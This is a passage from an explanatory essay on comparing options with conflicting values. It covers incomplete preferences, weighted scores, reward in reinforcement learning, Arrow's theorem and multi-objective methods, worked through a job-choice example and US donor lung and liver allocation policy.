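By contrast, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, gave people choices involving bets with unknown odds, and about half chose in a way that conflicts with holding two assumptions together. The first is that preferences are complete. The second, called certainty independence, is that mixing two bets with the same sure prize does not change which one a person prefers. An earlier version of the paper described the pattern as consistent with incomplete preferences, and reported that mistakes, misjudged probabilities and fear of regret could not explain it. The later wording is more careful, because someone with complete preferences could produce the same pattern by violating certainty independence.

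In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) also used monetary gambles, and let people say that they could not rank two of them. They based payments on preferences estimated from each person's answers, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. About 40% said at least once that they could not rank two gambles, though they did so infrequently. Inconsistencies and reversals became more common when people had to choose. Including cases inferred from behaviour raised the share to as much as 98%, so the result depends heavily on what counts as being unable to rank two gambles.

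*Difficult Decisions* sets bounds on the choices that very general models of complete preferences allow, to avoid relying on any one model. It treats choices outside the bounds as evidence that a person cannot rank the options. Choices that did not fit expected utility theory usually fell outside these wider bounds too. People who made such choices tended to randomise deliberately, which suggests that some of them use chance to settle choices they cannot otherwise make.

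These experiments make it hard to dismiss incomplete preferences as indifference or careless answering. But the results are compatible with the competing philosophical accounts, because a participant who can't rank two gambles might not know their own tastes, might be facing a borderline case, or might be right that neither gamble is better. The experiments also use small sums and consumer goods, which are far easier to compare than careers. If preferences are incomplete even when only money is at stake, they are probably incomplete more often when several values conflict, but these studies did not test that.

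### A practical check

A decider can look for a gap without settling the theory, by asking three questions.

The person choosing between Teacher and Surgeon could list the facts that are still uncertain and ask which of them would change the ranking. With weights from 0.4 to 0.7, the jobs would remain unranked if surgeons' hours turned out to deserve a family score of 3.5 or 4, but a score above 5 would make Surgeon better at every permissible weight. The hours are therefore worth investigating only if they might be short enough to score above 5. If no plausible discovery would settle the choice, the difficulty does not come from missing facts about the jobs.

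**Would a small improvement make one job better?** The person can imagine slightly shorter hours for the surgeon, and then a slightly more useful post for the teacher. If either change immediately makes the improved job the better one, the originals were equal or nearly so, and it matters little which one the person takes. If neither change does, the person can try larger ones to see how much improvement is needed. People's judgements vary from day to day, so the exercise is worth repeating later, without looking at the earlier answers.

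**Do reasonable weights give different rankings?** The person can write down the lowest and highest weights they could defend to someone they respect, and score the jobs at both ends. With only two values and a simple weighted sum, a job that wins at both ends wins at every weight in between. If different jobs win, narrowing the range may still help. At weights from 0.4 to 0.7, Researcher (7 and 5) is unranked against Teacher, because Teacher wins at 0.4 but Researcher wins by 6.4 to 6.3 at 0.7. If the person decides that 0.65 is the highest weight they could defend, Teacher beats Researcher throughout the range. Surgeon remains unranked against Teacher until the person can rule out every weight above 0.57 or every weight below it.

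## Combining several values into one score

A person who settles on one weight for usefulness can rank all four jobs, including Teacher and Surgeon. The arithmetic always produces a winner, so having one is no evidence that the person's values support it. A combined score represents what someone cares about only if their judgements already fit together in certain ways.

### When a weighted sum is justified

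A weighted sum is one kind of *additive score*, which turns an option's performance on each value into points and adds up the points. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that an additive score can represent a person's ranking if at least three values matter to them and the ranking meets these conditions:

- It is complete and transitive.
- It is continuous, so a tiny change in an option never makes it jump from clearly worse than another to clearly better.
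- The values are independent, meaning that the way the person trades some of them against each other does not depend on the level of the rest.

With only two values, the trade-offs have to satisfy an extra consistency condition.

Independence can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose the job-seeker scores jobs on usefulness, free time and closeness to home. Between two jobs near home, they prefer the one with more free time to the more useful one, because they would spend that time with their children. Between two jobs overseas that differ in the same way, they prefer the more useful one. No additive score fits both judgements, because two jobs in the same place get the same points for location, so location can't affect which of them scores higher. The job-seeker can repair the score by replacing free time with time for family.

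Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned such results into a practical method in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The analyst first checks independence by asking questions like the one about jobs overseas, then builds a scale for each value, and finally asks about trade-offs between them. Risky choices need a stronger form of independence. Suppose one coin toss gives either a job scoring 9 for usefulness and 7 for family time or one scoring 5 and 3, while another gives either a job scoring 9 and 3 or one scoring 5 and 7. Both tosses give an even chance of 9 or 5 for usefulness and of 7 or 3 for family time, so every additive score rates them equally. Someone who prefers the second toss because it cannot leave them with a job that is poor on both values needs a score that is not additive.

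Weighting the raw scores, as in the job table, also assumes that each point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. If going from 3 to 4 for family time matters more than going from 6 to 7, the person has to adjust the scale before applying the weights.

Plural values cast the most doubt on the completeness condition. Someone whose options are incommensurable can still use a score as a rule for deciding, but the score will not represent their ranking. Carissimo and Korecki (2023) observe in *Limits of Optimization* that the person may then create the objective by pursuing it.

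### The conditions for a single reward

The same question arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, the reward being a number it receives after each step. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, maximising the expected total reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what this requires. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. The ranking has to meet five conditions:

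1. It is complete.
2. It is transitive.
3. Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
4. If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed discount factor for that step, between 0 and 1.

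The first four are the standard conditions for expected utility, and they guarantee a score for each whole history. The fifth makes it possible to break that score into rewards that depend only on the latest step. If u is the score, r the reward and γ the discount factor, a history that starts with step t and continues with h is worth

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Bowling and colleagues proved that such rewards and discounts exist exactly when the ranking meets all five conditions.

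Some simple goals cannot be expressed by adding up a reward for each step. Suppose a robot turns left or right twice, and its designer wants it to turn the same way both times. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b on the first turn, and c and d on the second. The two good histories are worth a + c and b + d, and the two bad ones a + d and b + c. Both pairs have the same total, so the good histories cannot both be worth more than the bad ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward of this kind can express certain tasks, and gives efficient methods for checking whether a given task can be expressed. The designer could solve the problem by letting the robot observe which way it turned first.

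More memory does not help with a goal that breaks the first condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that encoding a goal as a single reward rules out incomparable and incommensurable outcomes.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. They meant a single reward number, and noted that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regarded methods with several separate rewards as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies that separate rewards are the more general approach.

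The theorem narrows the disagreement by showing that one reward is enough to express a goal that meets the five conditions, but not a goal that has gaps. There is also a practical reason to keep the separate scores. If someone's priorities change, they can use those scores to work out the new ranking of the jobs, which they cannot do from the totals of 13, 12, 12 and 11 alone.

### Three calculations with the job table

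Teacher and Surgeon tie when usefulness has a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. Surgeon scores 3 points higher than Teacher on usefulness and 4 points lower on family time, and at this weight the two differences cancel out.

If w is the weight on usefulness, Researcher scores 5 + 2w, Teacher 7 − w, and Surgeon 3 + 6w. Researcher beats Teacher only if w is above 2/3, and beats Surgeon only if w is below 1/2. Researcher therefore never scores highest, although no other job dominates it. A weighted sum can miss an undominated option whatever weights the decider tries.

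A different scoring formula can rank Researcher first. The best available scores are 9 for usefulness and 7 for family time. Teacher falls 3 short on usefulness, Surgeon falls 4 short on family time, and Researcher falls 2 short on each. Researcher is the best choice for someone who wants to keep the largest shortfall as small as possible.

The third calculation uses a common method for making different values comparable. The decider rescales each value so that the worst job on offer gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages the two scores. Teacher gets 0.25 for usefulness and 1 for family time, an average of 0.625. Surgeon gets 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. Suppose a fifth offer arrives, with raw scores of 9 for usefulness and 0 for family time. Surgeon dominates it, so nobody should want it.

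| Job | Score among four jobs | Score with the fifth job added |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Surgeon | 0.500 | 0.714 |
| Researcher | 0.500 | 0.607 |
| Clerk | 0.375 | 0.429 |
| Fifth job | – | 0.500 |

Surgeon now wins, although neither its scores nor Teacher's have changed. The new job widened the range for family time from 4 points to 7, so each point of family time counts for less. In terms of the original scores, the weight on usefulness has risen from 0.5 to 7/11, or about 0.64, which is above the 0.57 at which the two jobs tie.

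"Equal weights" here means that going from the worst to the best family score among the options matters as much as doing the same for usefulness. A person may believe this when family scores range from 3 to 7, but they can hardly also believe it when the scores range from 0 to 7, unless going from 0 to 3 is worth nothing. They should therefore fix the ranges before seeing the options, or reset the weights whenever a range changes.

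### Arrow's theorem within one person

This reversal is related to a famous result about voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules for combining voters' rankings into one ranking for society. The mathematics is the same if the "voters" are one person's values. Suppose there are at least three options, and the person knows only the order in which each value ranks them. It seems reasonable to ask for the following:

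- The rule always produces a complete and transitive overall ranking, whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every value ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each value orders those two options.
- No single value decides every comparison regardless of the others.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Giving one value absolute priority breaks the last condition. Preferring whichever option is better on most values breaks the first, as the mathematician Kenneth May found in an experiment published in 1954. May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

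| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. Someone who always picks the partner with the advantage on two of the three criteria therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Of the 62 students, 17 had these circular preferences. For them, none of the three partners was even maximal, since each lost to another. The other 45 gave consistent rankings, so conflicting criteria do not always produce circular preferences. The choices were imaginary, and some students may have answered differently with more at stake.

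A person can escape Arrow's theorem by using more information than the order of the options. Sen showed in 1970 that separate scores for each value are not enough if each scale has its own arbitrary unit. Rescaling to the range on offer is meant to solve this by taking the units from the list of options, which is why an irrelevant job could change the result. But if the person can say how much usefulness makes up for a given loss of family time, the units are comparable, and a weighted sum meets the natural counterparts of all four conditions. The zero points need not match, because they cancel out when the person compares two options.

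The theorem shows that the decider needs judgements about trade-offs to combine values, not that combining them is impossible. Some pluralists deny that people always have these judgements.

### Finding out people's weights

Few people can state a weight when asked, so researchers usually infer weights from choices between pairs of options. If someone chooses Teacher over Surgeon, their weight on usefulness is below 0.57. If they also choose Surgeon over Researcher, it is above 0.5. In practice, researchers ask many such questions and use a statistical model that allows for occasional mistakes.

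*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes a trial of this approach for kidney exchanges, which match patients with compatible donors. The researchers asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, fitted weights to the answers and built them into the matching algorithm. They advised against using these weights in a real exchange. Their comparisons included only two ages, for example, and they thought patients, donors and hospital staff should all have a say.

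Relying on a single survey also means assuming that people would give the same answers a week later. Boerstler and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), tested this by asking the same people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's answers repeatedly to separate deeply held views from passing ones.

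Repeating the question helps if a person's answers vary around a settled view. It helps less if the person considers any weight from 0.4 to 0.7 reasonable and so answers differently from day to day. Averaging those answers would give a weight of about 0.55 and rank Teacher above Surgeon, even though the person's considered view is that neither is better.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person with several priorities, each of which ranks whole decision rules, and no formula has to reconcile them. The usual statistical methods are a special case of this model in which two complications are absent.

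Some priorities concern the pattern of decisions rather than any single case. Suppose someone wants men and women to receive kidneys in proportion to their numbers on the waiting list. They cannot apply this priority to a choice between one man and one woman without knowing who received the other kidneys. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this type cannot be detected from pairwise answers, however many questions are asked. To detect them, a researcher has to ask about the rule as a whole.

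People can also be undecided for opposite reasons. Someone choosing between saving a thousand strangers and saving their own mother faces a conflict between powerful considerations, while someone choosing between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag has little at stake. A survey that forces an answer records a preference in both cases. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved conflicts between powerful considerations at random, with a bias or by following one overriding priority. The inferred preferences were much less accurate on some measures and slightly less accurate on others.

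Letting the simulated people report indecision made learning considerably faster, even when their answers did not distinguish conflict from indifference. This is probably because "I can't decide" shows roughly where the considerations balance, while a forced answer shows only which option the person chose. Real people might also say they are undecided to avoid an unpleasant question, which would reduce the benefit.

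### The score for allocating donor lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for matching donated organs to patients in the United States, under the federal Health Resources and Services Administration. Its old rules for lungs sorted patients into categories, and a category boundary could keep a patient from ranking higher however strong their other claims were. OPTN's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* proposed replacing the categories with a score out of 100, and the change took effect in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the score's original weights and those that replaced them in May 2026.

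| Basis for points | Maximum from March 2023 | Maximum from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant, over one year | 25 | 23.61 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant, over five years | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, immune sensitivity or height that makes matching harder | 15 | 14.17 |
| Age under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past donation of an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
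| Short distance between the donor and transplant hospitals | 10 | 15 |

Each item has a rating scale that turns the patient's details into points, and some scales are curved. Under the original weights, a patient expected to live through the whole next year without a transplant got no points for urgency. One expected to live for half the year got about 4 of the 25 possible points, and one expected to live for a quarter of it got about 11. The curve favours the sickest patients far more than a straight line would.

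In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the New York Cardiothoracic Transplant Consortium described how OPTN set the weights. The process took two years and included exercises in which nearly 200 clinicians, patients and administrators ranked the priorities. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped model the effects. According to the consortium, which opposes the 2026 weights, the lung committee limited the weight on distance to 10% because simulations showed that a low weight reduced deaths among the most urgent patients.

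OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting in the first year after the change to the score. Removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell by 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. These figures compare the periods before and after the change, so the score may not account for all of the improvement.

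Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients of other types can accept type O lungs too. Transplants for type O patients fell in the first three months of the new scoring system (OPTN, 2024), so OPTN changed the blood type scale on 27 September 2023. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, found that access had improved for short patients and women, but that type O patients and those with highly sensitive immune systems were still at a disadvantage.

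The next correction had a different purpose. The organisations that place donated organs are supposed to offer them in the order of the scores, but in 2024 they placed about 15% of lungs out of sequence. HRSA linked the rise to the new score, which had spread offers across more hospitals. The first 25 patients on a list typically came from about 15 transplant programmes, up from about 8. Working through the first 20 patients could take more than 11 hours.

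OPTN's Board asked the lung committee to consider giving more weight to distance. OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for 30 October describes simulations that varied this weight from 0 to 100% on the existing distance scale. Higher weights shortened journeys but were likely to increase deaths on the waiting list and worsen access for type O patients. New distance scales did better. One of them, with a weight of 15%, shortened journeys by about 100 nautical miles, while deaths rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Short patients, who already wait longer, still seemed likely to be worse off.

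On 17 November, all twelve committee members who voted recommended no change for the time being (OPTN, *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary*, 2025). Out-of-sequence placements had recently begun to fall without any change to the score, and members doubted that the score was the main cause. When asked for a second choice, nine members picked the 15% option and three abstained. Three days later, the Board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, *Board of Directors Meeting Summary*, 2025).

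The change is much larger than the move from 10% to 15% suggests, because the Board also replaced the distance scale. Under the old formulas, a patient whose hospital was 400 nautical miles from the donor gained about 1.3 points for distance over a patient whose hospital was 1,000 nautical miles away. Under the new one, the gain is 9 points. Suppose the two patients are otherwise alike, and the nearer one is expected to survive the whole coming year without a transplant. The old score put the distant patient first if they were expected to live for less than about 275 days of that year. Under the new score, the threshold is about 102 days.

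The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation strongly opposed the change, citing a lack of evidence (ISHLT, 2026). In June, OPTN's *Board of Directors Ad Hoc Meeting* (2026) recorded that staff were still developing reports on out-of-sequence placements for each organ, which would help show whether the change was working. The change expires in May 2027 unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it.

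### The case for explicit weights

Defenders of combined scores argue that every choice between conflicting values implies a trade-off, whether or not anyone states it. Someone has to receive each lung, so refusing to set weights would only hide the trade-offs in categories or in the habits of the people deciding, whereas people can at least inspect explicit weights.

Spizzirri (2026), a critic of fixed value systems, argues in *The Specification Trap* that conflicting values have no correct weights. But Spizzirri accepts that a system that keeps the values separate must eventually act, and must then rely on an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or human judgement.

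However, not every choice reveals a weight. Choosing Teacher over Surgeon shows at most that the weight on usefulness is no higher than 0.57, and it doesn't show even that if the person tossed a coin. No fixed weight fits the choice of Researcher from the four jobs. Compared with Teacher, this person has given up 2 points of family time for 1 of usefulness, yet they refuse to give up 2 more for the 2 extra points of usefulness that Surgeon offers. That is sensible if family time becomes more valuable as it runs short. Each choice involves a trade-off, but an analyst who always describes it with a fixed weight will sometimes be wrong.

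The claim about inspection is better supported. Because OPTN publishes its formulas, anyone can calculate how 600 miles compares with a shorter life expectancy. OPTN could trace the decline in type O transplants to one rating scale and change it within seven months of the launch. The committee could also test new weights in simulations before they affected patients. Each of these steps would have been much harder with unwritten judgements.

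But inspecting the score takes work, and someone who looked only at the headline weights would have missed most of the 2026 change. The published score also reflects the trade-offs people actually make only when they follow it, and in 2024 about one lung in seven went to someone other than the patient it indicated. Openness also doesn't settle who should make the final decision, since the committee and the Board saw the same simulations and disagreed about whether to act.

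Explicit weights are most valuable when an institution repeatedly makes the same kind of decision for people who are entitled to equal treatment. Those people can reasonably demand one rule, even if other rules would have been equally defensible. A person choosing a job once owes nobody that consistency. The tie at 4/7 is more useful to them as a question about whether they would give up 4 points of family time for 3 of usefulness. A clear answer settles the choice between Teacher and Surgeon without an exact weight. If they don't have one, entering 0.55 will put Teacher first but give them no new reason to take the job.

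## Comparing options without combining their values

A person can compare the four jobs on each value separately, even if they can't say how much family time a point of usefulness is worth. There are several ways to do this, and they give different results.

| Method | Jobs left | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dominated jobs | Teacher, Surgeon, Researcher | Which values to list |
| Take the most useful job with at least 5 for family time | Researcher | Which value to maximise, and where to set the limit on the other |
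| Put usefulness first, with family time only as a tie-breaker | Surgeon | Which value comes first |
| Require at least 5 on both values | Teacher, Researcher, Clerk | Where to set each minimum |

### Removing dominated options

Removing dominated options takes the least judgement because it uses only the order of the jobs on each value. A person who knows that Teacher ranks above Clerk on both values can drop Clerk without scoring either job.

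The result depends on which values are on the list. If the Clerk job is the only one near a sick parent, adding closeness to that parent as a third value brings the job back. A trivial value, such as the view from the office, could also bring it back, so a longer list is not always better. The filter also keeps options that few people would want. A job scoring 9.1 for usefulness and 0 for family time stays alongside Surgeon (9 and 3) because it scores 0.1 higher for usefulness.

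A dominated option can be worth keeping in reserve. If the school withdraws the Teacher offer, Clerk has the best family score of the three remaining jobs, so neither of the others dominates it.

### Setting a constraint

A *constraint* is a limit that an option must meet on one value while the decider maximises another. The choice of job changes as the limit on family time rises:

| Minimum for family time | Most useful job that meets it |
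|---|---|
| 3 or lower | Surgeon |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Researcher |
| Above 5, up to 7 | Teacher |
| Above 7 | None |

The choice also depends on which value the person maximises. Someone who maximises family time and requires at least 5 for usefulness chooses Teacher instead of Researcher.

Constraints work badly for options just below the minimum. If the minimum for family time is 5, a job scoring 10 for usefulness and 4.9 for family time loses to Researcher (7 and 5), although most people would probably prefer the first job. Family time above the minimum also doesn't count, so two equally useful jobs scoring 5 and 8 for family time tie, even though the second dominates the first. Breaking ties by family time solves the second problem.

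In *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, Lin (2025) proposes a constrained rule for allocating donated livers. The rule maximises the expected benefit of transplants, but doctors may not pass over a patient at high risk of dying soon for a marginal or uncertain gain.

### Strict priority

Under *strict priority*, the second value counts only when options tie on the first. Surgeon wins if usefulness comes first, and Teacher wins if family time does. With usefulness first, a job scoring 9.01 for usefulness and 0 for family time would beat Surgeon, so a gain of 0.01 in usefulness outweighs the loss of all family time. Measuring usefulness more precisely leaves fewer ties, which makes family time matter even less.

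One fix, treating small differences as ties, can make the ranking circular. If the person ignores differences in usefulness of 2 points or less, Researcher beats Surgeon and Teacher beats Researcher, both on family time. But Surgeon is 3 points more useful than Teacher, so Surgeon beats Teacher.

Strict priority also differs mathematically from a heavy weight. On a finite list of jobs, a large enough weight on usefulness gives the same ranking, but if both scores can take any value in a range, no objective function can represent strict priority. Such a function would need a separate interval of numbers for each level of usefulness, to rank equally useful jobs by family time, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would then contain its own fraction, but there are more levels of usefulness than fractions.

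*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes a proposal by the medical ethicist Robert Veatch to rank principles of justice above maximising benefit. The proposal would be hard to defend if it put any improvement in equality, however small, ahead of saving any number of lives. The article suggests using formal requirements of justice as guardrails. This makes them closer to constraints, which a policy has to meet but within which it can pursue the greatest benefit.

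### Minimum standards

Requiring a score of at least 5 on both values removes Surgeon but keeps Clerk, even though Teacher is better on both. A satisficer takes the first acceptable job, whereas someone using this method keeps every acceptable job. They can then safely remove the dominated ones, such as Clerk, because any job that dominates an acceptable job must also be acceptable. That leaves Teacher and Researcher.

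If the minimum standards are too high, no option passes. Several modest standards can also rule out most options when applied together. If each of ten unrelated standards rules out a fifth of the options, only about 11% pass them all.

### Computing the Pareto set

The options that remain after removing all the dominated ones form the *Pareto set*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If the list of options is finite, a program can find this set by comparing every pair. Four jobs make six pairs and a thousand make 499,500, which a computer can still compare quickly.

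When there are too many options to list, such as every possible shape for a wing, engineers often use *multi-objective optimisation*, which finds undominated options without examining every option. One approach is to maximise a weighted sum many times with different weights. This misses some undominated options, such as Researcher on the job table. A second approach is to maximise one value repeatedly, changing a limit on the others each time. On the job table, raising the minimum for family time finds Surgeon, Researcher and Teacher, which are all the undominated jobs. A third approach, the *evolutionary algorithm*, starts with a random group of options, favours the undominated ones, combines and alters them to make new options, and repeats. It can handle very complicated problems, but it usually can't guarantee that no better option exists.

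*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to sequences of actions. The program receives a separate reward for each value at every step. Some methods train it many times with different weights on the rewards. Others work backwards from the end, as in solving a game, but record every undominated combination of future rewards at each position instead of a single best score.

Those records can become very long. Suppose a program makes ten choices, each of which gives points to one of two values. The first choice gives 1 point, the second 2, the third 4, and so on up to 512. Every sequence of choices splits the same 1,023 points differently between the two values, so all 1,024 sequences are undominated.

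For a program that repeats a task, the set of undominated options also depends on whether averages matter. Someone who tossed a coin between Teacher and Surgeon would average 7.5 for usefulness and 5 for family time, which dominates Researcher. The owner of a delivery robot that makes thousands of trips may care about such an average. But a person choosing one career would become either a teacher or a surgeon and never get the average, so they have no reason to drop Researcher.

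### Why the Pareto set grows with the number of values

Suppose 100 jobs have unrelated scores on each value, with no ties. With two values, usefulness and family time, about five jobs are undominated on average. If we list the jobs from most to least useful, the tenth is undominated only if it has more family time than the nine above it, and the chance of that is 1 in 10. The chances for all 100 jobs, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on to 1/100, add up to 5.2. A similar calculation works for longer lists of values.

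| Number of values | Average number of undominated jobs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

One job dominates another only if it scores higher on every value. With ten unrelated values, the chance that a given job dominates another is 1 in 1,024, so even when each job is compared with 99 others, most are not dominated. The number of undominated jobs rises when values conflict, as usefulness and family time often do, and falls when a job that scores well on one value tends to score well on the others.

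Wang notes that engineers usually use the Pareto set as a first filter, not as a guide to action. With ten values, this filter removes very few options. Adding minimum standards, unlike adding values, can only shorten the list.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

A long list of values also takes more communication to agree on. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models a group of N people and AI systems who exchange messages about M objectives. They finish when, with high probability, their estimates for each objective differ by no more than a margin ε. Nayebi proves that in some cases every possible method has to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

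M × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. The result holds even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a small list.

The theorem supports this conclusion less strongly than it may seem to. It describes the worst case, and going from five objectives to fifty only multiplies the minimum amount of communication by ten. That amount becomes impractical if the number of objectives is enormous, for example close to the number of situations an AI system could face. Nayebi's general method of reaching agreement may require much more communication, because its guaranteed limit on the number of messages includes a term that grows with the cube of the number of objectives.

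Nayebi summarised the result in a LessWrong forum post, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*. A reader replied that 30 trillion tokens of training text already contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits take far fewer resources to provide than others. The theorem counts bits but not the resources each one takes, so it does not establish what resources alignment would require in practice.

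In this model, two people can also agree on every score and still disagree about which job to take. Both may accept that Surgeon scores 9 and 3, while Teacher scores 6 and 7, but make the trade-off between the two values differently.

### The simulation of US liver allocation

Sharing donated livers over a wider area lets them reach sicker patients and reduces differences between regions, but it increases transport time and cost. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution* (Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, 2019) simulated seven types of distribution policy.

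| Type of policy | How location affects priority | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised districts | Patients in the donor's district get priority | Number and boundaries of districts |
| Acuity circles | Offers move out through three circles, one narrow band of urgency at a time | Radii and an urgency cut-off |
| Broader two-circle | As above, with wider bands for urgent patients | Radii and an urgency cut-off |
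| Concentric circles | Nearer circles come first, with no urgency bands | Two radii |
| Population circles | As above, but each circle expands until it contains enough patients | Two population sizes |
| Continuous scoring | Each patient's score falls steadily with distance | Penalty for distance |
| Binned continuous scoring | As above, with distance rounded to 50 nautical miles | Penalty for distance |

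Continuous scoring usually starts from a patient's MELD score, which rises with the risk of dying soon without a transplant, and subtracts λ points for each nautical mile of distance. Suppose one patient has a MELD score of 30 and is 100 miles away, and another has 34 and is 500 miles away. If λ is 0.01, both score 29. A smaller λ favours the sicker patient, and a larger one favours the nearer patient. If λ is zero, distance does not count and livers are shared nationally. The policy also gives strict priority to patients in Status 1, the most urgent category, if they are within 600 miles.

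The simulations used patient and donor records from 2010 and 2011, and the researchers averaged 20 runs for each policy. They recorded deaths before and after transplant, the number of transplants, travel distance and time, and the share of livers flown. To measure regional inequality, they recorded how much the typical MELD score at transplant varied between areas. If patients in one area usually get a liver at a score of 25 and those in another at 35, the second group has to become sicker to get one. They also broke down deaths and transplants by age, sex, race, area and whether the patient had liver cancer.

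According to Wang, the study compared hundreds of versions of these policies and plotted the results as *trade-off curves*, with each policy as a point and one outcome on each axis. Policymakers can discard the dominated policies, but any policy on the curve that does better than another on one outcome does worse on the other outcome. Each policy ranks patients automatically once its settings are fixed, but the researchers left the choice between the undominated policies to the transplant community.

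Some improvements did not require this kind of trade-off. The team had also built a machine-learning score, OPOM, to predict deaths more accurately than MELD. In simulations under the existing districts, replacing MELD with OPOM prevented an average of 418 deaths a year. Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020), in *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, report that continuous scoring with OPOM had the lowest overall mortality of the policies compared. But they doubted whether the transplant community would accept a "black box". If it also matters that patients can understand why someone else came first, the policy with the fewest deaths may do badly by that standard.

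The curves also depend on the simulator's accuracy. Kasiske and colleagues compared its predictions with what happened after a 2013 policy gave patients with MELD scores of 35 or more wider access to livers. The simulator predicted that these patients' transplant rate would rise from 862 to 1,258 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list. The actual rate rose from 1,086 to 1,478. They concluded that the simulator reliably predicts only the direction of change, partly because it cannot predict changes in which organs hospitals accept.

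One exception in their figures is patients in Status 1A, for whom the simulator predicted a rise in the death rate from 458 to 502, but the actual rate fell from 542 to 396. The category is small, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a policy that results in a few fewer deaths than another in simulation may not result in fewer deaths in practice.

In February 2020 the United States introduced acuity circles to allocate donor livers. Critics said the circles ignored population density, according to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* (2025). A circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia covers the whole mid-Atlantic region, while one around Salt Lake City covers mostly sparsely populated land. Population circles, one of the seven simulated types, would adjust for this difference in density.

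In 2018 OPTN, the national transplant network, decided to move all organs to continuous scoring. Its *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to compare the possible criteria in pairs, to help the committee set priorities. Later, *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* searched for weights that would reduce deaths without exceeding the current travel burden, and kept the existing special priority for children and Status 1 patients. By July 2025 the federal government had ordered a pause in the work (OPTN liver committee, 2025). By December the network's policy oversight committee had backed a narrower set of changes by 13 votes to 0 (OPTN Executive Committee, 2025).

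### A trade-off curve for lungs

Several of the same researchers helped design the lung score that took effect in 2023. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2024), in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe how they used constraints on outcomes to choose the weights:

1. They simulated 10,000 sets of weights, 20 times each.
2. They fitted simple formulas that predict outcomes, such as deaths and travel distance, from the weights.
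3. They searched for the weights with the fewest predicted deaths on the waiting list, subject to a limit on travel distance.
4. They repeated the search with different limits to draw a trade-off curve.

The curve showed that at a weight of about 10% on distance, the median lung travelled about 175 nautical miles, and that travel beyond that distance prevented fewer additional deaths per mile. The curve informed the lung committee's choice of 10%, but the committee still had to decide when preventing another death no longer justified the extra travel.

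The researchers had also required that differences in transplant rates between blood types not grow. The requirement held in the simulations, but in practice transplants for type O patients still fell at first. A constraint on a predicted outcome protects people only to the extent that the prediction is accurate. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, describe the older lung simulator, last updated in 2015, as outdated.

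### Are constraints only weights in disguise?

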